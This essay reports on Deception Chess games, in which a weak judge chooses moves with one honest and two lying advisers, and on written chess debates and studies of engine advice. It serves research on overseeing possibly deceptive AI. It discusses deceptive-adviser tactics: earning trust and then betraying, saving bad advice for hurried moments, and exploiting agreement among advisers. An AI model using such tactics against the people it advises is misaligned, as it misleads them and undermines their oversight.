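Zane published the report on the first game, *Deception Chess*, on 3 November 2023, nine days after asking for volunteers. A player called Alex A was the judge, and Zane was the honest adviser. Two other LessWrong users, aphyer and AdamYedidia (Adam from here on), were trying to make Alex lose. Somebody outside the game drew the roles and told each adviser theirs in private. Zane therefore knew that both of the others were lying, but neither liar could be certain which of the other two was honest.

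A suitable opponent was hard to find. Zane put Alex at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation scale and the advisers at 1500 to 1600. Zane thought this gap was too small for any program to beat Alex every time and still lose to the advisers every time. They settled on Komodo 12, a Chess.com program with a listed rating of 1600. Chess.com overrates its computer players, so Zane guessed Komodo's real strength was 1200 to 1300. At the midpoints of these estimates, Alex alone would score about 9 points in 100 games against Komodo, and an adviser would score about 85. A judge who picked one adviser at random and copied that adviser's every move could expect about 28 points, if following a liar always led to a loss.

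Everyone talked in the same Discord chat room, and Alex posted a screenshot after each move. Play was limited to three hours in one sitting, and Alex had nearly all of that time because Komodo replied within seconds. The game took about two and a half hours.

### Game 1: good advice from the liars

Alex won a coin flip and had White. Aphyer and Adam knew the opening better than Zane did. They didn't want to give themselves away at once, so they began by recommending good moves, and Alex played them. At move 6 the liars correctly named the usual continuation, a bishop check on b5. Zane preferred the quieter 6.d3, hoping to keep an extra pawn, and Alex agreed. If Alex had looked up the position in an opening book, the liars would have seemed more reliable than the honest adviser.

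One move later, Black's bishop came to g4 and attacked White's queen. Adam recommended answering with the bishop check, which would have temporarily left the queen under attack. The group found this too risky and chose 7.f3, which blocked the attack with a pawn. Adam later suspected that his suggestion had made Alex distrust him. The two moves were about equally good by the engine's evaluation, so Adam may have lost trust over sound advice.

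By move 16 White was a pawn ahead and the remaining bishops faced each other. Zane strongly recommended exchanging them to simplify the position. Aphyer objected that this would let Black bring the queen out to g5, and Alex quickly played 16.Bc5 instead. Aphyer was right about the queen but left out what White would gain from the exchange. An extra pawn usually becomes more valuable as pieces come off the board, and a judge with two lying advisers has fewer chances to go wrong in a simple position.

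### A bad move with little opposition

White's first big mistake was the next move, 17.d6, which pushed a pawn deep into Black's position. Adam suggested it, and hardly anyone objected. Zane had looked at two replies, capturing the pawn and moving a pawn to c6, and saw that White would do well after either. Komodo instead played 17...b6, attacking the bishop that helped defend the advanced pawn.

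At this point the engine recommended retreating the bishop and giving up the pawn. Zane instead proposed pushing the pawn again, to d7, where it attacked a rook, and Alex followed this advice too. Black captured the pawn on move 23, but Alex won another pawn in return two moves later.

Alex noted who had recommended 17.d6, but an honest adviser could easily have recommended it too, since Zane examined the move and found nothing wrong with it. The record of the next few moves would have been just as confusing, because the honest adviser's recommendation to continue with 18.d7 was also wrong. Land, the chess master, thought that almost any human advice looks deceptive against a reasonably strong opponent, and the problem appeared here even though Komodo wasn't especially strong.

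### An invented worry that was true

At move 21 Alex had to choose between moving the queen to d5, in the middle of the board, where it would attack both of Black's rooks, and d3, where it would be safer but less active. Zane argued for d5, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer also believed d5 was clearly the best move, so he argued against it. He told Alex that the queen might get trapped there and that Zane's suggestion was probably a plot to help Black. Alex trusted him and played 21.Qd3.

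When the players analysed the game with an engine, they found that 21.Qd3 had been the best move. After 21.Qd5, Black could have given check with the bishop on e3 and then moved it to d4, cutting off the queen's retreat. The bishop would have blocked the file, and White's own pawns on c4 and e4 blocked the diagonals on either side. If White had captured the bishop, a Black pawn could have replaced it on d4. Aphyer had made up the danger to get Alex to play a weaker move, but it turned out to be real. He later thought his largest contribution to the game had been saving Alex from a blunder that might have lost it.

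This exchange gave Alex strong but misleading evidence about which adviser to trust. Aphyer, who was lying, had given a specific warning that fitted the position, while Zane had recommended a move that looked risky. An engine would have confirmed the warning, so even a judge who could check every recommendation perfectly would have trusted Aphyer more after move 21.

The incident also shows how much the liars' plans depended on their own skill at chess. They had to know which moves were bad to sabotage Alex on purpose. A much stronger liar would not have made Aphyer's mistake, and Zane did not expect a hostile AI system to correct someone else's error by accident.

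### The repeated Kh1 and the rejected f7

From around move 28, Adam kept suggesting that Alex move his king into the corner with Kh1. Alex and the other two advisers thought it was a terrible move. Adam later explained that he kept insisting because backing down without a concrete line that refuted Kh1 would have looked dishonest. He reasoned that an honest adviser would know the other two were lying, so would have no reason to be persuaded by them, and would give little weight to the opinion of Alex, a much weaker player. The suggestion became a running joke, but Adam didn't think it made much difference, because Alex already had almost no trust in him.

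A reader suggested an easier option: an honest adviser could stand by the first recommendation but offer an acceptable second choice. Adam could have done this without saying the others had convinced him. But his reasoning does make stubbornness a poor sign of lying. Zane, too, had good reason to hold out against two known liars. Only a refutation that everybody could verify would have obliged an honest adviser to give way.

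During the same part of the game, Zane had trouble getting good moves accepted. At move 27 Zane suggested queen to f3, but nobody agreed. Alex pushed a pawn instead and played the queen move one turn later. Komodo then gave away a pawn and made another simple mistake, after which Zane recommended 30.f7.

This pawn move gave check and attacked Black's queen. Black could capture the pawn, but White could then exchange queens and rooks and would still have an extra pawn in the ending. Zane thought this ending was winning. The others were suspicious because an adviser who might be lying was proposing to give up a pawn for a vague later advantage. Alex played 30.Qc6 instead. Black replied with an irrelevant pawn move, and Alex then advanced the pawn to f7. With White's queen on c6, Black's rook could not capture the pawn without exposing the queen behind it, so the advance won the queen for a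 rook and a pawn.

Rejecting 30.f7 did not hurt Alex in this game, but against an opponent who defended better, he might not have got another chance as good. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been wiser not to recommend suspicious-looking moves, even sound ones. Miller and colleagues described this choice in 2020, pointing out that an adviser may help more by recommending a plainer move that the judge will accept. Zane found the idea risky, because an adviser who hides its real opinion for the judge's good is not being fully honest.

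A reader suggested a way to avoid this concealment. The adviser names the move it thinks best, admits that the move looks suspicious, and recommends a safer one in case the judge doubts its honesty. A deceptive adviser could use the same words to present a bad second move as safe. The judge would still have to check the second move, but that should be easier if the adviser chose it for its simplicity.

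### Judging moves instead of people

Alex was winning easily when Adam admitted that he was one of the liars and resigned. Zane had forgotten to ask in advance for everyone's guesses, so Aphyer resigned by private message, and Zane told Alex only that the remaining liar had given up. That left Aphyer and Zane as the possible honest advisers, and Alex put 70% on Aphyer. Zane was the honest one, and the 30% Alex gave him was lower than the 50% chance of picking him at random.

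Adam had the same two candidates and was 90% sure that Zane was honest. He was about as strong as the other advisers, which may have helped him recognise a sincere mistake, and he was lying himself, so he knew what a liar would be trying to do. Two guesses are too few to show which of these advantages mattered.

Alex won despite guessing wrong because he had mostly not tried to work out who was honest. On each turn he compared the recommended moves and asked which would leave him in the better position, and he did not set tests for the advisers. He believed every move he played had come from at least one adviser. Many were moves he would not have considered on his own but recognised as good once he saw them, and he could tell he was playing better than usual.

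He also avoided positions that seemed risky, even when most of the advisers recommended them. This was a reasonable response to known deception, since a bad quiet move usually does less damage than a bad risky one. At move 21 his caution led him to the best move, although Aphyer's false accusation also pushed him toward it. But caution counted against 30.f7 too, so it did not alone separate the liars' advice from Zane's.

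A judge who checks each move, whoever recommends it, can still catch a bad one from an adviser who has been waiting for a moment to betray them. Once a judge decides that an adviser is honest, they will probably stop checking that adviser's recommendations. Alex didn't keep judging moves entirely separate from judging advisers, though. By Aphyer's account, on at least one turn Adam and Zane both wanted one move, and Aphyer called it fine but mentioned another he might prefer. Alex played Aphyer's move without telling anyone or asking the other two about it.

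### When all three advisers agree

Alex treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence that a move was good. One of them had to be honest, so they could all agree on a bad move only if the honest one misjudged it. A judge can use this evidence without understanding anything about the position.

A move that all three recommend is about as reliable as the honest adviser's chess, and sometimes less. Suppose the honest adviser's recommendations are sound with probability q, and both liars endorse a sound one with probability s and an unsound one with probability t. When all three agree, the probability that the move is sound is

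qs / (qs + (1 − q)t).

If the liars endorse the honest adviser's good and bad recommendations equally often, the chance that a recommendation they endorse is good equals q, the share of all the honest adviser's recommendations that are good. If q is 90% and the liars endorse only half of the good recommendations but all of the bad ones, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If they endorse only one in ten of the good ones and still all of the bad ones, it falls to about 47%.

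To do this, the liars must recognise the honest adviser's mistakes, which is difficult for people of the same strength and easy for someone with an engine. The first game had examples of both success and failure at this, though either may have been luck. At move 17 a liar proposed a bad move that the honest adviser didn't recognise as bad, and the advisers disagreed too little to warn Alex. At move 21 all three advisers apparently believed in a move that could have lost the game. If Aphyer had said what he thought, all three would have advised Alex to play it.

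Liars can also keep the judge from relying on agreement between advisers by disagreeing whenever the honest adviser is right. The judge must then choose between conflicting recommendations. Aphyer and Adam often agreed with the honest adviser in the opening because they wanted Alex to trust them, which helped him reach a good position.

### Why the liars failed

Aphyer blamed his own strategy. He had planned to be almost entirely honest at first, gain Alex's trust and betray him later, but he overestimated both Komodo and the time he had. By his count, Komodo gave away a pawn and a half in the opening for no reason, and its position collapsed after move 25. He had steered Alex towards slightly weaker moves but never did any real damage. He thought he could quite likely have sabotaged the game if Komodo had lasted another 15 moves.

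If he was right, Alex's misplaced trust was harmless only because the game ended early. Until then, Aphyer's advice had been close to what an honest adviser would give, and Alex could follow most of it safely. The win is therefore weak evidence that Alex would have noticed the betrayal. Alex had not caught either liar in a carefully prepared betrayal, and he trusted Aphyer more than anyone else when the game stopped.

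Adam had attacked sooner, and Aphyer thought this more aggressive approach had worked better. Adam recommended 17.d6, the most damaging advice from either liar, but by the time of Kh1 nobody listened to him. A liar who attacks early has to do enough harm with one move to make up for losing influence over the rest. Waiting risks leaving nothing important to decide. If every move had, say, a 5% chance of settling the game, a liar who waited 15 moves would miss the opportunity about 54% of the time.

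Komodo also made the liars' task harder because, as a reader pointed out, most computer opponents of this kind don't set traps. When an opponent sets a trap, a liar can just keep quiet and let the judge fall into it. Against Komodo, Adam and Aphyer had to talk Alex into making a mistake. The reader suggested using a human opponent or a program trained to beat people, such as an easier version of the Leela bot that plays without its queen.

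### Game 2: a beginner loses a winning position

The judge in the second game, Max Thibodeaux, was new to chess. Conor Bekaert was his honest adviser, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were the liars. All three advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, so they were much further above their judge than Zane's group had been above Alex. The opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was again somewhat inflated. The discussion again took place on Discord, and the three-hour limit was the same.

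Max had Black and was unsure of chess notation. The advisers suggested a pawn or knight move for his second turn, but he brought out a bishop, probably because he had misunderstood them. Komodo soon made a mistake that left a pawn open to capture, and Max took it on Blake's advice. At move 15 the advisers suggested 15...h6, but Max mixed up the squares and played 15...g6. A pawn on h6 would have guarded g5. Instead, White was able to move its queen there two turns later and offer to exchange queens.

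Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens. Black was a pawn ahead with the pieces otherwise level, and without queens on the board a beginner would have had much less to watch for. Blake and Henri wanted 17...Ng4, and Max followed their advice. Conor had also favoured exchanging bishops at move 10, but the group chose a pawn move.

Max sometimes followed Conor's advice. At move 14 he brought out a bishop, as Conor suggested, before going after a pawn that the liars wanted him to attack at once, and he followed Conor again at move 18. But the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next one or two moves with him, so they argued mostly about general strategy. Conor found it harder to justify his advice on those terms. Each side can name a principle that supports almost any plan, and a beginner doesn't know which principle matters more in the position.

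Then Komodo made another mistake, and Max's knight captured a pawn with check. White's king moved to d1. Max was now three pawns ahead, and his knight was attacking a rook in the corner. The queens stood next to each other, and only White's was protected. Blake suggested taking the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the group was short of time. Max immediately played 22...Nxa1, and White took his queen.

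Max could have exchanged queens first and captured the rook on the next move, which would have left him far ahead. The case against 22...Nxa1 was also much simpler than the earlier arguments about strategy. White needed only one move to refute the capture, so Conor had an objection that even a beginner could have checked on the board. After 22...Nxa1, Max had little chance, and Komodo checkmated him on move 34.

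Zane attributed the loss mainly to lack of time. Max often made decisions quickly because he was afraid of running out of time later, and Blake took advantage of this. The game used only a little over two of the three hours, so Max averaged less than four minutes a move. Part of the problem was how he divided his time. Moves where one adviser warns of a blunder deserve more time than routine ones, but a beginner has trouble telling which moves are routine.

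### The liar Max did not know about

After the game, Max was sure that Blake had been lying, but he had not realised that there were two liars. When Zane told him, Max correctly named Henri as the other, with 90% confidence.

His misunderstanding changed what he could reasonably infer from agreement between advisers. If only one of three advisers is lying, any two who agree must include an honest one, so siding with the majority makes sense. With two liars, the majority can consist entirely of liars. When Blake and Henri both opposed the queen exchange at move 17, Max had reason to think that at least one of them was honest. The more certain he became that Blake was lying, the more reason he had to trust Henri.

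Alex won his game but misidentified the honest adviser, while Max identified a liar without help but lost after following that liar's advice. It is unclear whether Max was already sure about Blake at move 22 or became sure only after the queen was lost, when it was too late to help him.

### Whether confusion and haste belong to the test

Zane listed the short time limit and the confusion over notation and rules as confounders, meaning outside factors that made the result harder to interpret. A reader objected that these were part of what the experiment was supposed to measure, because people supervising a much more capable AI system will also be confused and will not have time to work everything out for themselves.

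Another reader accepted this about time but not about notation. Most legal moves in a typical chess position are terrible, so a player who keeps choosing the wrong square would lose even with three trustworthy advisers. The first reader answered that people make the same kind of mistake in real work, such as getting a programming language's notation wrong or slipping up in basic algebra, and that such errors could ruin an attempt at AI alignment even if all the advice was honest. On this view, good advisers should anticipate and prevent their judge's mistakes, and the experiment should test whether they can.

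The disagreement then turned to how much a judge should know. The reader who wanted to exclude notation errors compared Max's position to that of a grandmother who has never written code and is given a hard programming task with an AI adviser, and said nobody would put her in charge of aligning an advanced AI system. The reply was that everyone alive may be about as unprepared for the skills that turn out to matter with superintelligence as she is for programming. The same reader thought the programming task, with advisers of varying honesty, might be an even better experiment than chess.

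One suggestion was that honest advisers could stop after the first misunderstanding and spend a few minutes teaching the judge the notation. If fear of deception made the judge refuse, or made the honest adviser expect a refusal, that would be a useful finding about deception. Conor had explained some of the notation during the opening, as had Zane, who took no part in the discussion of moves, but this didn't prevent the mistake at move 15.

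Zane agreed that the confusion over notation was unintended and didn't think it matched the real problem well. People working on alignment may not know which actions will achieve their goal, but Zane expected them to understand the goal, with survival as a clear test of success. Zane also conceded that the time limit was part of the design, so "confounder" had been the wrong word, but still thought a longer game would be a more accurate model.

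One side wants to measure whether a person with advisers of doubtful honesty gets good results, so every cause of failure counts, including a misread square. The other wants to measure how much harm deception does, which requires knowing what would have happened without it. A game with three honest advisers, which commenters had asked for before the first game, would have provided that comparison. If Max lost such games just as often, the liars could not be the main reason for his losses.

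Max's notation errors did not lose him this game, since he still had a winning position at move 22. A liar then recommended the decisive blunder, the honest adviser objected, and Max played it in a hurry. Haste and deception both contributed to the blunder, and their effects can't be separated in this game. A liar has good reason to save bad advice for when the judge is rushed, so a test without any time pressure would remove one of the liar's methods.

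One reader suggested even shorter games, because four to six games of 20 to 30 minutes each might teach more than one two-hour game. The judge could consult the advisers only on critical moves. Zane replied that giving, comparing and discussing three recommendations takes much longer than a minute. At 20 minutes for 40 moves, a judge would have 30 seconds per move. The reader expected people to shorten their discussions, but Max's loss suggests that a hurried judge may not hear the most important objection.

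After the first game, Zane planned to find players with better-matched ratings and schedules, allow more time where possible and collect far more data. After the second, Zane aimed to start longer repetitions soon, but none took place. Looking back, Zane still found the concept interesting but wasn't sure how much praise two games deserved.

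## Readers judging a written chess debate

In *AI debate*, which GreaterWrong dates to 22 November 2023, Richard Willis gave readers two chess positions, each with two advisers who disagreed about the best move, and asked which move they would play. A debate about a critical position presents the judge with a lie immediately. In a whole game, a lie can do much damage in only a few positions, so a judge may play for two hours and hear only three lies.

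Willis presented the advisers as AI systems but wrote all their words himself. For the first position, he posted a complete argument, and readers knew that one adviser was honest and the other deceptive. For the second, readers could question the advisers in the comments, and he told them only that at least one was deceptive. He thought the positions would suit players rated below 1700 on Chess.com or below 1500 by FIDE, the international chess federation. He asked readers not to use an engine, to avoid moving the pieces if they could, and to answer before looking at other people's responses.

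### Whether to exchange queens

In the first position, Black could exchange queens at once with ...Qxb5 or move the queen to c5 and leave the exchange to White. The honest adviser recommended ...Qc5. Black would then push a pawn to c6 to drive White's queen away and bring a bishop to b3 to control the d-file. The deceptive adviser recommended ...Qxb5. White would recapture with a pawn, leaving two white pawns on the same file, and Black's knight would reach a strong square on c5.

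Each adviser then attacked the other's move. The deceptive adviser called ...Qc5 too slow and gave a line in which White wins a pawn and later attacks a rook and a bishop with one knight. The honest adviser extended this line to its nineteenth half-move, where Black gives check, wins two pawns and reaches a winning ending. The honest adviser also accused the other of hiding behind complications, and offered an earlier alternative for Black that was weaker but easier to evaluate.

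Five readers posted a choice:

| Stated rating | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2100, US Chess Federation | ...Qxb5 | The move looked natural, and Black's bishop and knight seemed better than White's |
| 1900, Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | White's pawns would be doubled, and the honest adviser's objection seemed weak |
| About 1450, Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | The honest adviser's long line was impossible to check and seemed deceptive |
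| About 1400, Chess.com | Leaned towards ...Qc5 | The deceptive adviser proposed a drastic change without covering White's options |
| Not stated | ...Qc5 | ...Qxb5 looked like a human's move, and ...Qc5 like a computer's |

The stronger move was ...Qc5, so two of the five readers were right, about as many as guessing would produce. The two highest-rated readers both chose the weaker move, although they were well above the level Willis had in mind.

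Their mistake was small, however. Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in value for a good test. Black stands better after either one, though he expected White to hold a draw after ...Qxb5. The reader rated 2100 had also thought ...Qc5 was probably all right and felt confident about Black's chances after ...Qxb5. The honest adviser was right to prefer ...Qc5 but argued for it badly. The same reader called the adviser's case against ...Qxb5 "total nonsense", and Willis agreed that the position at the end of that argument was better for Black.

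A better argument was that Black's bishop, once it reaches b3, controls the d-file and also attacks a white pawn on a4. Willis thought his explanations had not shown how dominant this makes Black. The honest adviser mentioned the attack on the pawn only briefly, after the nineteen half-moves. The reader rated 2100 had missed it. Willis considered this reader a better player than himself, so his only advantage as an adviser was knowing the answer.

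### Suspicion of the wrong adviser

Nem, the LessWrong user rated about 1450, gave the most detailed account of how a judge came to trust the wrong side. Nem spent 20 to 25 minutes on the position and at first believed the honest adviser, because they too thought White's queen would be in danger if it took the pawn on b7.

Then nem noticed that the honest adviser had not mentioned ...Bc4, a promising bishop move in reply to White's rook move. The line the adviser gave instead was too long to follow, and it seemed to let White's queen capture an undefended knight. Nem still preferred the move ...Qc5 but no longer trusted the person recommending it, and so chose ...Qxb5.

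Stockfish later showed that taking the knight would have allowed checkmate in two moves. It confirmed that ...Bc4 was the best move in that line, so nem had found a real gap in the honest adviser's analysis. A judge who finds a better move than the adviser has reason to doubt the adviser's skill, but nem took it as a reason to doubt the adviser's honesty.

Nem had also spent so much effort checking the honest adviser that they were too tired to examine the deceptive one as closely. They thought they might have distrusted the deceptive adviser just as much if they had started with it. When a judge can't follow either adviser's lines to the end, the adviser they examine harder will usually look worse.

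The reader rated about 1400 noticed that the deceptive adviser assumed White would recapture the queen with a pawn and ignored the recapture with a knight. This made the reader rightly suspicious. The reader rated 2100 also noticed the omission and found it strange, but still chose ...Qxb5. Willis had left out the knight recapture only to keep the text short. He remarked that his readers differed a good deal in what they found suspicious.

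The reader who gave no rating reached the right move mostly by guessing how Willis had found the moves. Before looking at any lines, this reader put about 60% on the theory that Willis had first considered the natural ...Qxb5 and then found ...Qc5 with a computer. In fact, the position was a variation on a problem from the book *Strategic Chess Exercises*. The reader also had a chess argument against ...Qxb5, but Willis replied that it overlooked a rook move. The reader worried that success by this method would partly invalidate the experiment, since the method doesn't depend on the advice. A deceptive adviser with an engine could also easily exploit it by looking for bad moves that no human would think of.

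Two of the five said they used Stockfish, but only after choosing. Willis could not check this, or whether people had read earlier answers before posting their own.

### Questioning both advisers

In the second position White was to move. The honest adviser recommended h3, a quiet pawn move that protects a pawn on g4 so that White can prepare to advance it later. The deceptive adviser recommended h4, which prepares to advance the g4 pawn on the next move. If Black captured that pawn, the deceptive adviser had a series of sacrifices and checks that would leave White with a rook for a knight or bishop. The adviser also warned that if White waited, Black would play ...Ne4 and equalise.

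The advisers answered readers' questions but did not reply to each other, so a reader had to put one side's claims to the other. Nem was the only reader to question the advisers at length, and had also discovered that Willis had left a white knight off the board.

Nem thought asking questions gave a judge an advantage, because the judge can hide how much they have worked out and use one adviser to test the other. Nem showed the honest adviser a position, without saying where it came from, and asked whether White was in trouble. The position arises if White plays h4, Black answers ...Ne4, the pieces on e4 are exchanged and White pushes a pawn to f5. The honest adviser said it was good for White. That answer may well have been correct, but it encouraged nem to trust h4, a move the honest adviser opposed.

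Nem asked the deceptive adviser whether White's king would be too exposed after h4, and whether Black's queen could take the pawn. The adviser replied that White would chase the queen away and get a crushing attack. The reader rated about 1400 distrusted the adviser for not mentioning the capture before nem asked. Nem then asked how Black would equalise after h3 and received a plausible plan.

Finally, nem tried a bluff. They told both advisers that they trusted neither and would choose between two moves of their own, g5 and Kh1, and demanded a quick opinion on which was better. An adviser who believed this and wanted White to lose would have a reason to recommend the worse move, but the two moves were about equally good. The honest adviser slightly preferred Kh1 because its tactics were simpler for a human, and repeated that only h3 gave White an advantage. The deceptive adviser slightly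 preferred g5.

Willis, who was writing for both advisers, also suspected that nem was bluffing, so neither adviser could be fooled. He thought two separate advisers who couldn't see each other's answers might have diverged more. Nem later suggested a version that would work even if the advisers recognized the bluff. The judge would announce the bluff but use a random number to leave a one-in-three chance of really playing one of the judge's own moves, as long as both advisers agreed that neither was a major blunder. A deceptive adviser would then have to take the question seriously.

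### A confident wrong choice

Nem was 75% confident that the deceptive adviser was the trustworthy one, and played h4. They had been much less sure in the first debate, and thought they could reach about 85% with more time.

The engine's evaluation, in pawns, was about +2 after h3, 0 after g5 or Kh1, and −2 after h4. Nem's choice of h4 was therefore about 4 pawns worse than the honest adviser's move and 2 pawns worse than either of Nem's own ideas, g5 and Kh1. Tossing a coin to decide which adviser to follow would also have been better, with an average evaluation of about 0. However, Nem had named g5 and Kh1 as part of a bluff and might not have played either without advice.

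By the formula from the 2020 oracle proposal, advice that could gain or lose 200 centipawns is worth following when the adviser is more than 50% likely to be honest. Nem was right to follow the advice at 75% confidence, but that confidence was too high. A single wrong answer would not normally prove this, because a judge whose 75% confidence is accurate still gets about one in four such choices wrong. The better evidence is that none of nem's questions dealt with Black's capture on g4, the reply that made h4 a blunder. After seeing the engine's analysis, nem concluded for this reason that they had been far too confident.

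### The question that was missing

Nem had asked the deceptive adviser what was wrong with h3 but never asked the honest adviser what was wrong with h4. Willis thought that asking the honest adviser about the tactics behind h4 would have exposed the disagreement. A judge needs no chess knowledge to ask each adviser for the best objection to the other's move.

Nem also had a strong hint from the honest adviser, who had mentioned while answering the bluff that after Kh1 Black could capture on g4, and that White could then play the same sacrifices and checks the deceptive adviser was relying on. White would end up with a rook against a knight and a pawn, which is five points against four by the usual count. The honest adviser still considered Black slightly better, because the position was blocked and the knight would be more active than White's rooks. This assessment applied to Kh1, so it did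 not strictly contradict the case for h4. But the next eight moves were the same in both lines, and nem could have asked whether the assessment changed if White started with h4.

Willis pointed out that the judge could also have questioned the claim that ...Ne4 equalises against h3. White can exchange that knight and reach a winning ending because Black's remaining bishop is so poor. The deceptive adviser had recommended this exchange when defending h4, but left it out when explaining how Black would hold after h3. Nem had both answers, and a judge who compared them could have asked why White shouldn't exchange the knight after h3 too. Noticing the difference would have taken little skill at chess.

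These questions would have revealed the disagreement, but nem would still have had to decide whom to believe. Even with Stockfish's analysis, they could not see after twelve half-moves why Black was winning. They doubted they would have caught the mistake, and estimated that catching it would have taken at least two more questions to the honest adviser, and probably more.

### Concrete lines and general principles

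Willis had expected intuitive moves and short explanations to be easier for readers. The responses to the first debate convinced him that advisers cannot settle a dispute by arguing over tactical lines, because each position allows too many continuations. Nem reported being unable to rule out hidden traps once a line was about three moves long. The reader rated 1900 did not try to replay the longest line and doubted that it mattered, since nothing forced the players to follow it.

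But Willis did not think the advisers could rely on general principles either. Whether a move works depends on concrete lines, and both sides can cite principles equally well. In his first debate, for example, the deceptive adviser promised Black a good knight against a bad bishop, and the claim was fair, since Black does stand better after ...Qxb5. In the second, the deceptive adviser promised White the same advantage after h4, while Willis used Black's bad bishop to explain why h3 was best. The principle is sound, but a judge can't tell from it alone which move makes best use of it.

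An honest adviser can give the line of moves that proves the point, but the judge can't follow it and may take its complexity as a sign of deception, as nem did. The adviser can instead give a principle, but the liar can answer with another.

Readers suggested ways to make the arguments easier to judge. The reader rated 1900 suggested a longer debate with shallower lines, but doubted that this would be enough. Willis also came to favour more, shorter lines. Nem wanted the advisers to finish arguing about one move before starting on the other, because following both at once was too much. Nem's change would make it easier to give both advisers equal attention, but it wouldn't make a nineteen-half-move line easier to check.

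Better positions would help too. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane adopted Willis's idea of using isolated positions and set standards for choosing them. One move should be clearly better than all others and ideally decide the game. Advisers rated about 2000 should almost always find it, and the judge should not be able to. Willis's first position has no clearly best move. His second comes much closer to having one, since the engine rated h3 about two pawns better than the other moves it scored.

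Zane also wanted mostly positions that depend on long-term advantages, because a judge can often verify a tactical solution without help. Such positions would keep the test from being too easy, but they would also lead the advisers to argue from general principles again. A reader recommended composed studies, in which one side has to find the only sequence of moves that wins or draws, but expected players rated 2000 to find most of them very hard. The reader added that the advisers could look up the solutions. They would then be in the same situation as Willis, who knew that ...Qc5 was the better move but could not persuade his strongest readers to play it.

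## Using honest advice from a stronger chess player

A judge who knows that an adviser is honest and much stronger can play every recommended move, whereas Willis's readers had to decide which adviser to believe. A beginner who copies Stockfish's every move plays exactly as well as Stockfish. By the rating formula, a player rated 1100 should score about 0.3 points in 100 games against an opponent rated 2100, but more than 99 by copying an adviser rated 3050.

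Honest advice can at most raise the judge's play to the advisor's level, and the judge can get that full benefit by following the advice without understanding chess. In the second game of Deception Chess, Max would probably have beaten Komodo if he had known that Conor was honest and followed all of his advice.

Copying the adviser's moves works only while the adviser supplies a complete move every turn and is almost always right. A player who trains with an engine at home has to play the tournament without it, and sometimes finds that a move the engine rated highly leads to a position they can't handle. Most of the research on honest chess advice studies situations like these, where the judge has to do more than copy.

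### Suggestions with and without reasons

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested whether weak chess players improve after an engine advises them, and whether giving them reasons as well as moves helps. Das and Chernova recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and required everyone to pass a short test on the rules. They randomly assigned participants to four conditions and removed eight people who missed a day or won every game, which left 60 participants, an average of 15 per condition.

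Participants played White against Stockfish in endgames with at most 12 pieces. With perfect play, White could win each endgame in fewer than five moves, and participants had ten moves to do it. On each of three consecutive days, they played three games without advice, three with whatever help their condition provided, and three more without advice. Das and Chernova scored only the games without advice.

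In the instructional games, one group received no help. Another saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board, as in most chess apps. The other two groups saw the highlighted move and a written reason for it. The groups with help received recommendations for about six moves a game, or about 18 a day.

A program generated the reasons from Stockfish's evaluation, a weighted sum of more than 100 factors such as mobility (the number of legal moves a side has), danger to the king, and passed pawns (which can advance safely towards the far side of the board). The program put the factors on a common scale, picked those that counted most for the recommended move and turned them into sentences. If a participant proposed a move from the worst third of the legal moves, the program gave a reason against it. For one of the two groups, the program could also point out an immediate capture or check,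 or an approaching checkmate. Stockfish's evaluation had no separate factors for these, so Das and Chernova added them by hand and gave them more weight than the rest.

On the first day, the groups performed about equally well. The differences grew over the next two days, and the group with the fuller reasons improved most. It had a significantly higher win percentage than the group that practised without help, and its moves ranked significantly higher among the legal moves. Its win percentage was also significantly higher than that of the group that saw only highlighted moves, though its moves did not rank significantly higher. No other comparison was significant, so neither highlighted moves alone nor reasons drawn only from Stockfish's evaluation did significantly better than unaided practice.

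Das and Chernova conclude that reasons help if they cover the task completely. That is plausible, but the fuller reasons did not help significantly more than the simpler ones, so the trial doesn't establish that the added content made the difference. The added content also suited the test very well, because every position had a quick win. A participant who had read several times that a checkmate was close may simply have learned to look for one. With about 15 people per group, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit from highlighting alone.

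Ranking moves is a crude measure because it ignores how much worse one move is than another. In a position with 30 legal moves, the second-best move scores about 97 out of 100 even if only the best move wins. This may be why the win percentages and the rankings did not always agree.

Participants showed the improvement in games they played without help, so in that sense it outlasted the advice. Half of the scored games on the second and third days came before that day's advice. Das and Chernova found no significant change within a single session, only from day to day. The trial ended on the third day, so it did not test whether the improvement lasted a week.

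Participants also rated how much they had improved. The group with the fuller reasons gave itself significantly higher ratings than the unaided group and the group with highlighted moves on all three days, including the first, when it played no better than they did. The group with the simpler reasons gave itself higher ratings than the unaided group on the first two days, but never played significantly better. Evidently, reasons can make people feel they are learning before their play measurably improves, or even if it never does. A judge's sense of having understood the advice is therefore a poor guide to how well they would perform without it.

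The trial measures what participants learned from honest advice. This doesn't show how often they followed the recommendations while they had them, since a participant could have copied every highlighted move without learning anything.

### Why the strongest player can be the worse partner

Das and Chernova's participants knew in advance which games they would have to play alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the weaker player may have to take over at any moment. It used two kinds of team chess, with a strong "senior" and a weak "junior" on each side.

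In the tag-team version, a coin flip before every move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the partners may not consult each other. In the other version, called "hand and brain", the senior (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior (the hand) decides which knight to move and where. People also play hand and brain for fun. Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often picks a worse move that suits his partner better.

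The opposing senior was always Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Hamade and colleagues estimate that the version they used has a rating of about 3050. The juniors were copies of Maia, a human-like program. They were trained on games by people rated 1100 on the chess site Lichess, which is roughly the 20th percentile of its players.

Leela can be the wrong partner in a tag team because it chooses moves as if it will play every later move itself. In an invented example, its preferred move gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the senior also plays the team's next move, but only 50% if the junior does. A quieter move gives 80% and 70%. Leela chooses the first move, but if a fair coin decides who plays next, that move gives the team a 70% chance on average and the quieter one gives 75%.

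Hamade and colleagues built three seniors that take the junior into account:

- The "tree" agent adds AlphaZero's method of search to Maia, so it explores the continuations that a player like Maia would choose.
- The "expector" agent calculates an average like the one above. In the tag team, it looks two turns ahead, considers all four combinations of who might play them, and picks the move with the best average.
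- The "attuned" agent is Leela after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.
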